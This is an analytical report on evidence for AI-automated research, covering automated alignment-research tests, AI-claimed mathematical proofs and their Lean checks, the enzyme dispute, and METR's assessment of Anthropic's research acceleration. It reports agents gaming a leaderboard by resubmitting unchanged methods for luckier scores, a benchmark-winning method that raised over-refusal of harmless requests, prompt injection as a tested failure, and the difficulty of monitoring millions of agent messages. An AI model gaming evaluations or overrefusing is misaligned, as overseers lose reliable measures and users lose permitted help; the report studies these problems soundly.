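| Fixed in advance | The question | The failure, the model to train, the benchmarks and the training time |
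| Attempts | One finished paper per run | About 150 scored methods per failure |

Research is scoreable if people can specify, before the work starts, a test that separates better answers from worse ones. In open-ended research, deciding what to test is part of the work. Checking a mathematical proof by computer is scoreable, but choosing a theorem worth proving is open-ended. Most projects involve both kinds of work, which makes company-wide measures of research automation hard to interpret.

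The two tests differ in all four rows of the table, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed, but some of the additional experiments help. Chen and colleagues ran one team of agents against a single benchmark for prompt injection, a failure in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the team hadn't been scored on, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 12%.

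The success of the main experiment therefore depended heavily on people first choosing several good benchmarks. In a week-long run on a larger model, the method with the highest safety score reached 48, while the best method the rules allowed reached 22. The higher-scoring method made the model refuse more harmless requests, and the rules excluded it only because people had foreseen this shortcut and added a check for it. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to choose their own data and measures, and the reviewers' main complaints were about those choices.

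Lack of feedback is a less convincing explanation for the rejected papers. The agents received many reviews that identified real faults, and they had money left to act on them. They also received numerical ratings (the personality agent's first was 3 out of 10), but each rating covered a whole paper and didn't show whether a particular change to the method helped. An agent with a benchmark score for each method can try something else and keep whatever scores higher, but when a reviewer finds its data unconvincing, it has to work out what data would be convincing.

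Agents had already outperformed people on another scoreable problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Chen and colleagues first titled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which fits the evidence better.

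### Choosing the best of many attempts

Suppose agents produce 150 candidate solutions to a problem and three of them work. If a perfect test exists, it will identify those three, and the other 147 don't matter. With such a test, an agent that succeeds only 2% of the time is very useful, provided that each attempt takes few resources.

Now suppose the test passes 90% of the solutions that work and 10% of those that don't. It will pass about 2.7 good solutions and 14.7 bad ones, so a solution that passes has only a 16% chance of working. Making more attempts doesn't improve that chance. With 1,500 solutions, about 27 good ones and 147 bad ones would pass, so the chance would still be 16%.

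A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it is equally accurate, about 2.4 good solutions and 1.5 bad ones pass both tests, and the chance that a passing solution works rises to 62%. But if both tests miss the same errors, the bad solutions that passed the first will pass the second too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of this outcome for alignment research, where many tasks are hard to supervise. Agents' work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer could become confident in an unsafe system.

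Selection also inflates scores. If 150 methods all truly close 40% of a gap, and the scoring program's random error is typically 5 points, the best of them will score about 53% through luck alone. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents exploited this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent, in its reasoning, described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The study's monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though the true number may be higher, and 26 of the 39 were resubmissions of this kind. Only one of the 26 reached the top three of its leaderboard.

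Chen and colleagues' best protection against false winners was an audit that played no part in the selection. In it, one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour, and another rates the worst moment of each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, the winning method 5.7, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4. Training had made the model more honest, but the winner's higher benchmark score apparently brought no further improvement. The winner had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but only about 28% of the gap between 7.5 and a perfect 1 on the audit. This may be because the audit is harder, since it is adversarial and counts the worst moment. On prompt injection, the same audit calculation gives 86%, so the benchmarks don't always overstate how well a method works.

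Human judgement can also be unreliable. Some developers have tried to prove their agents' research ability by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and mention only the acceptances. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. A developer who submitted enough mediocre papers would therefore probably get a few accepted.

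### What two rejected papers can establish

Both agents did all the engineering for a multi-day research project with no technical help except the repair to OpenClaw, so current agents can do this at least sometimes.

Two rejected papers are far too few to show how often agents fail at the research itself. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The surveyed collaborators' median estimate of the chance of an acceptable paper was 30%, and at that rate two failures would occur 49% of the time. The rejections alone are therefore weak evidence against even fairly optimistic estimates. The low scores and the logs are stronger evidence, since neither paper came close to acceptance and the same mistakes recurred in the repeat run and in two earlier pilot runs. But those runs reused the same two questions, so they add little evidence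 about other topics.

The limits on the agents also make the results less certain. The agents had six days, much less than the original authors spent, and the original training runs used far more computing. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused and that the reviewers objected more to the choice of experiments than to their number. That is persuasive for these runs, but not for an agent that manages its time better. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to repeat the evaluation on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

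Even a low success rate could be valuable in a large population of agents if somebody could find the successes. If agents wrote a thousand papers and 5% were good, somebody would have to find 50 good papers among 950 others. Reviews as careful as those in the shadow evaluations take an expert days per paper. AI referees are the obvious substitute, but these runs don't show whether they can recognize a good paper. The referee sub-agents correctly rejected every draft, but every draft was bad, so a referee that rejects everything would have done equally well, even though it would miss all 50 good papers in the larger set.

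## Claimed discoveries in mathematics and biology

Mathematics should be the easiest science in which to check the work of many agents, because a computer can verify a proof that no person has read. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had settled a famous problem about the motion of fluids. In October the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Computers have checked part of this work, but people still have to establish what the agents proved, how much help they had, and whether the results are new.

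### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* is the pressure divided by the density, *ν* is the viscosity, which tends to smooth out motion, and *f* is any outside force. Mathematicians have wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

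The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, the motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts on the fluid. Under C and D, the motion doesn't always stay smooth for some smooth starting motion and smooth outside force. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's system proved C and D. In the proof, a force sets a resting fluid in motion, and a vortex spirals inward, stretching and speeding up while its energy stays finite. The proof doesn't settle whether smooth motion can break down without an outside force.

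OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they tried the model on all six that remained open and a few other problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

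The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff divided them into groups whose members could exchange messages, and gave the groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on A and B while others worked on C and D. The agents first succeeded on an easier problem, the same question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can break down even with no outside force.

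OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and shared them with the other groups. Partway through, they switched the agents to a newer version of the model. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce a version that a computer could check.

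The run is strong evidence that many agents can cooperate, which was the least supported part of Amodei's claim. It is weaker evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary, because OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a smaller group and the model improved during the run. Staff also did some of the coordinating by deciding which problem should get more agents and which ideas to share.

The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, too many for anyone to have followed the work closely. At ten seconds per message, one person would need 7,500 hours to read them all, or over four working years. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout, but its staff depended on another AI system to find the ideas they used to steer the work.

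### The drafts in Codex

The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. Their result was a breakdown in the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI acknowledges that they reached this result first.

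Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on or had access to their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. This left the training question open, because a model can learn from a document in training without opening it later. He says he asked again about training and got no answer. Buckmaster said he was making no accusation.

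OpenAI later stated that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considered it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule this out. De-identification removes names and similar details, but the mathematical ideas left in the data can still be useful.

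OpenAI's best evidence of independence is that the proofs differ considerably and that its Euler result needs no outside force. These differences make simple copying unlikely, but they don't exclude a smaller influence, such as a model learning that one approach was promising. The rumour itself was also useful information, since it encouraged OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on computing, according to The Pioneer, for problems that might otherwise have seemed hopeless. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether other scientists can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work.

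### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof as a paper and as code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user can define a whole number as even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. If *a* = *k* + *k* and *b* = *m* + *m*, then *a* + *b* = (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*), so *a* + *b* is even. A small core program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and theorems it has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

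Agents can make thousands of failed attempts at a proof without using any expert's time. A reviewer should still confirm that the file contains no extra assumptions and no use of "sorry", a keyword that lets a user leave a gap in a proof and fill it later.

Lean cannot determine whether the theorem is the one people wanted to prove. Suppose the user mistakenly defined a number as even if it equals *k* + *m* for some whole numbers *k* and *m*. Every whole number would then count as even, and Lean would accept a valid proof of a useless theorem. In the Navier–Stokes case, a reviewer has to confirm that the formal statement requires positive viscosity, a smooth force and finite energy. If it allowed an infinite force, a breakdown would be easy to produce and would not settle the problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted the same need for human confirmation when OpenAI published ten earlier results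 in August.

Confirming that a formal proof states the right problem can take far less work than reading the proof. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages and the Lean code to about a million lines. OpenAI convened a committee of five outside physicists to check that the code matched the problem, and on 10 November the committee said it was satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Its members said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released.

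### When the paper and the code differ

Readers may assume that a verified Lean file also verifies the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why it may not. They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a faulty school-level proof into Lean. The theorem was that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. This is true, but the proof relied on the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)². At *x* = 0 these give −1, while the correct value is 1. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean accepted the file might conclude that the original argument was sound.

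Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma, a smaller result that the main proof uses, bounds the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives. The paper's bound depends on *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest results in the Lean code need *m* + 5, so the code proves something weaker than the paper claims, by a slightly different method. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, with a substantially different argument.

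The Lean code still supports the theorem, and none of this shows that the paper contains a mistake. But Lean checked a weaker version of the lemma than the one in the paper, so a mathematician who wants to use the paper's version in other work cannot rely on that check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the written proof still needs ordinary peer review.

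Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can reliably translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This doesn't rule out an accurate translation of a particular paper. AI can also help find mismatches. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the lemma with its Lean version, it identified the extra derivative in under four minutes, although they had already told it which lemma to examine.

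### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families, with results from the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) explains that the manuscripts cover fewer than 722 separate problems, because a family may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough.

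Some of the claims would be major discoveries if correct, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate answers to hard problems, and a solution to a 1940s question about operator algebras. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, about how to publish the work. The group has not endorsed the proofs. It also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists cannot use.

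Readers soon found errors. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, but that figure is not an estimate of the error rate, since few people could have read much of the collection in a day. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point, and OpenAI warned that the others might have problems.

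### The cost of checking

If an expert needed 20 hours to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take 14,440 hours, or about eight working years of 1,800 hours each. Twenty hours would be quick for a difficult proof, since careful review of a major result can take months.

Reviewers could save time by checking only the main result in each of the 372 families. At 20 hours each, this would take 7,440 hours, or a little over four years. If confirming a formal statement takes only four hours, and 42% of the main results have one, the total falls to about 4,940 hours. If OpenAI formalised every main result, the total would fall to about 1,490 hours, or ten months. These times are assumptions, but they illustrate how much Lean could help. They exclude checking for novelty and understanding why a theorem is true.

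A hundred mathematicians could complete the original 14,440 hours of review in about a month only if each of them could review any paper. But an expert on operator algebras may be unable to judge a paper on algorithms, and only a handful of people may know some of the topics well enough. Reviewers would therefore fall further behind with each release unless the developer formalised more of the results or published fewer.

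OpenAI has arranged specialist review for some of its larger claims. One, from late October, is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams would lead the review. The model produced the proof on 16 October and a Lean version the next day.

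Claims have also come from outside OpenAI. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The same day, he and Buckmaster published a paper claiming that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down with no outside force, the case OpenAI's proof had left open.

Reports conflict on how far outsiders have checked the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it. A few days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the teams had yet publicly confirmed that either formal statement matched the real problem. Both reports could be right if the specialists had checked only that the code ran correctly. University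 of Oxford number theorist James Maynard was 98 or 99% certain that the Riemann proof was correct.

| Claim | Check by computer | Outside check by people |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Complete Lean proof | Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean supports the theorem, but found that it doesn't match the paper |
| The 722 manuscripts | Lean versions of about 42% of main results | Incomplete; OpenAI withdrew three and revised 14 |
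| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lean proof | Three specialists appointed to lead the review |
| Yang–Mills, first half | About a million lines of Lean | Five physicists confirmed that the code matches the problem |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean proof | Conflicting reports |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Lean code, but the team had not released a numerical certificate that the proof needs | None reported |

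The Clay Mathematics Institute described the original Navier–Stokes problem as "apparently" solved, with analysis and verification still to come, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

### A fixed set of open problems

OpenAI's 372 families amount to about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. This figure isn't a success rate, because the company decided which results were worth publishing and many may still contain errors.

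Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test provides a more controlled comparison. It gives every model the same 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with the same fixed budget for each problem, so a developer can't choose the problems after seeing which ones its model solved.

The test also distinguishes an official run from all attempts, and the two totals can differ widely. A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem per attempt would solve about two of the 68 in a single run. With 20 independent attempts at each problem, it would solve about 31 at least once. The higher total might fairly describe a large population of agents, but it would greatly exaggerate what one agent could do within the official budget.

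### The enzyme dispute and the audit of Kosmos

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). Enzymes are molecules, usually proteins, that speed up chemical reactions in living things. A research group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

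These accounts may be compatible, because different contributors can supply the question, data, idea and experiment that a discovery like this needs. If the Copenhagen group is right, people had identified the system as worth studying and supplied findings before Claude contributed, but Claude might still have had the idea that made sense of those findings. The experiment is a separate contribution, since a language model cannot test an enzyme without people or laboratory equipment.

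The best evidence for Claude's contribution would be a prediction that was missing from the group's material and that an experiment later confirmed. Checking for one would require comparing what the group shared with what Claude wrote. Without that comparison, Anthropic's word "helped" could mean anything from supplying the central idea to writing a useful summary.

An earlier paper, *Kosmos* (Mitchener and colleagues, 2025), describes an "AI Scientist" that takes a goal and a dataset, spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and searching published papers, then writes a report that links each statement to code or a source. Independent scientists assessed the large amount of text in the system's reports by checking a sample of statements, and judged 79.4% of them accurate. They judged about 86% of the statements based on data analysis accurate and 82% of those from the literature, but only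 about 58% of those that combined evidence into an interpretation.

The average therefore overstates the accuracy of the statements that matter most, because a discovery usually depends on an interpretation. Errors also accumulate. If a conclusion needs five statements to be true, and each has an independent 79.4% chance, all five will be true only about 32% of the time. Readers can use such an audit to judge how much to trust a system's reports in general, but they still have to check any particular finding they want to use. OpenAI handled errors differently in its October release, publishing the whole collection and correcting it as problems emerged.

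### What a discovery claim must establish

A correct result may not be new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found existing solutions in papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the main database of these problems. SiliconANGLE recounts that Bloom called the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation" and Weil deleted it. The search was still useful because it found solutions that a specialist had missed.

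A result can also be only partly new. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from GPT-6 Astra in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Bloom called them "big news", but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean cannot detect unoriginal ideas or missing citations, since it accepts a copied proof as readily as an original one. Somebody has to search the literature, and the people best able to recognise an uncredited idea are often the few who work on the same question.

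Outsiders find it harder to establish that a result is independent of supplied data, because they cannot inspect a company's training data. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem in their shadow evaluations by choosing papers that were not yet public. That protection weakens if scientists write their drafts with AI tools and a developer trains new models on those sessions. A developer could record which user data entered each training run and let an independent auditor search the record for a disputed draft. Failure to find the draft would be good evidence of independence, but its presence would not by itself prove that the model used it.

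Even a new, independent and correct result may owe a lot to the people who ran the agents, for example if their prompt suggested a method instead of only stating the problem. OpenAI said that nearly every paper in the October release came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

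In his note on the Riemann proof, Alpöge wrote that he had chosen the approach and directed the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them might make no sense. His account makes it easier to divide the credit, but it also shows that he cannot yet explain the whole proof to anyone who wants to check it, even though he directed the work.

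## METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to many of its records. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Measuring how much the daily use of agents speeds up a company's research requires such records, because a single paper or proof is poor evidence of it. Outsiders rarely see these records, and until then the public had relied mainly on what the companies reported about themselves.

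### The companies' own measures

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, which runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI leads the work under human supervision. Anthropic sampled pieces of its work and had its own models grade them. The share graded AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

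If the models graded both months the same way, a grading error is unlikely to explain so large a rise. The level is less certain. Suppose a researcher suggests a better dataset over lunch, and a colleague passes the idea to Claude in one line. A model grading the written record would attribute nearly everything to Claude and could miss that the decisive idea came from a person. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress, since the work it leads may be the more routine part.

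OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. This help may explain how OpenAI can claim its intern handles days-long work, although Naam found its agents reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Helping the agents also takes staff time, since 1,000 such successes would include more than 500 that needed intervention.

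No outsider had checked either measure. *When AI Builds AI*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that public evidence on automated AI research is insufficient and depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### The access METR had

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces the assessment's list of the data METR saw. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, counts of code changes, and spending on agents over time. It also conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld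 information it considered too sensitive.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR doesn't accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and tokens for evaluations. METR still depended on Anthropic for all the internal data, and the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely also did some of the analysis. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports a broader concern among experts that AI companies choose who reviews them.

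METR's assessment produced several numbers that are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it describes | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgement of how fast Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
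| About 80% | Share of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI | Very uncertain |
| About 12 times | Productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported | Informal polls and interviews |

The 80% figure comes from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In its own summary, METR more cautiously attributes "a majority" of the speed-up to AI.

### From a steeper line to a cause

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In an index of this kind, a model of ability *A* should score about

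1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *k* describes how sharply scores rise with ability. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Researchers can then compare a new model with an old one even if the new model gets full marks on the old tests, because models in between have taken both the easy tests and the hard ones.

Plotting the models' scores against time lets one compare the slope before and after October 2025. If Anthropic's models had been gaining 10 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.9 would mean they now gain 19. METR describes this as roughly two years of historical progress in one. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in fitting the lines to the scores, but not for whether a point on the index represents the same amount of useful ability everywhere on the scale.

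The result depends on unreleased models that outsiders can't test. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model, gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed. As thezvi points out, one could argue this from the released models alone.

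Anthropic trains its models with more computing power every year, but the line's earlier slope already reflected that steady growth. Training compute could explain the steeper slope only if it had started growing faster, and METR was confident that it had not.

If growth in training compute contributed the same amount as before, research must have sped up more than overall progress did. Suppose that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growth in training compute and half from research, such as better algorithms and data. If the earlier pace is 1, each contributed 0.5. For the pace to reach 1.9 with the same contribution from compute, research must now contribute 1.4, or 2.8 times as much as before. The equal split is only an assumption, but the conclusion holds for any split in which both contributed.

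METR then had to judge how much of the extra research progress came from AI, because it couldn't repeat the year without Claude. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, but METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. An 80% share of the speed-up is also much less than 80% of total progress. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 40% of current progress, and without it Anthropic would still be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. If the pace actually rose to only 1.3 times its old level, the same 80% share means AI accounts for about 18% of current progress.

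Money is another possible cause. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Companies can spend revenue on staff and computing for experiments as well as on training runs, so money could have contributed even if training compute did not grow faster.

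Another possible explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI found that industry-wide progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as others. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it probably includes models from the older, slower trend. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If a fairer baseline were 25% higher, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

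### Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress

Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering them.

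People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers thought afterwards that AI had shortened their work by 20%, but the work took 19% longer with AI. The trial used AI tools from early 2025. In a progress report the following February, METR (2026) thought that newer tools probably sped developers up, but that its trial method had become unreliable.

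Even an accurate figure for individuals would not apply to the whole company. Suppose AI makes people 12 times faster at a share *p* of their work and doesn't affect the rest. Their overall speed rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/12)

If *p* is 70%, they work 2.8 times faster, and the remaining 30% of the old work now takes up most of their day. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already encountered it. Claude produced so much code that human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This gives a company a reason to cut back on review while the amount of code that needs it is growing.

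Experiments also need chips, and working faster doesn't supply more of them. If research progress grows only with the square root of staff speed when computing power is fixed, the factor of 2.8 falls to 1.7. If research also accounted for half of earlier progress, as in the example above, overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, or 1.7 times as fast with *p* at 90%. These assumptions are illustrative, but under them a 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

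Some of the extra output may also be less useful. A researcher who makes twelve graphs in the time one used to take may call herself twelve times as productive, even if she learns most of what she needs from the first.

Other estimates of the effect on staff are lower than the polls. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates with low confidence that AI sped up the staff's labour by a factor of 1.55, and suggests that well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5 than 4. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If agents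 write twice as many lines as people do for the same job, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done.

### How far outsiders can rely on the estimate

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. It acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes disagreement within METR's team.

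Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reasons for the redactions, which are that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing the methods could worsen the problem METR was investigating. But it applies only to publication. A government could read the full report in confidence, and thezvi proposes that Congress subpoena it.

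The index also favours work that is easy to check. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR may have overstated the acceleration if progress has sped up only on tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Such tasks leave out open-ended work, at which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed. Anthropic could therefore be improving its models' programming twice as fast as before while their research judgement improves at the old pace.

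METR also says its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, more automation could speed up progress again, and the index has sometimes understated growth in models' practical effects. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues reported rapid gains for public models, which is useful support because their tests don't depend on Anthropic's confidential records.

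Some observers expect much faster change. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation index and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points reaches it in October 2026. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the remaining work is harder to automate.

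METR's estimate also affects Anthropic's safety commitments. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for risks from its models, including the risk that AI greatly speeds up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk, partly because of a staff survey with problems in its sample size, questions and framing. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also concluded that the public version of the risk report, published in August, understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have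 crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

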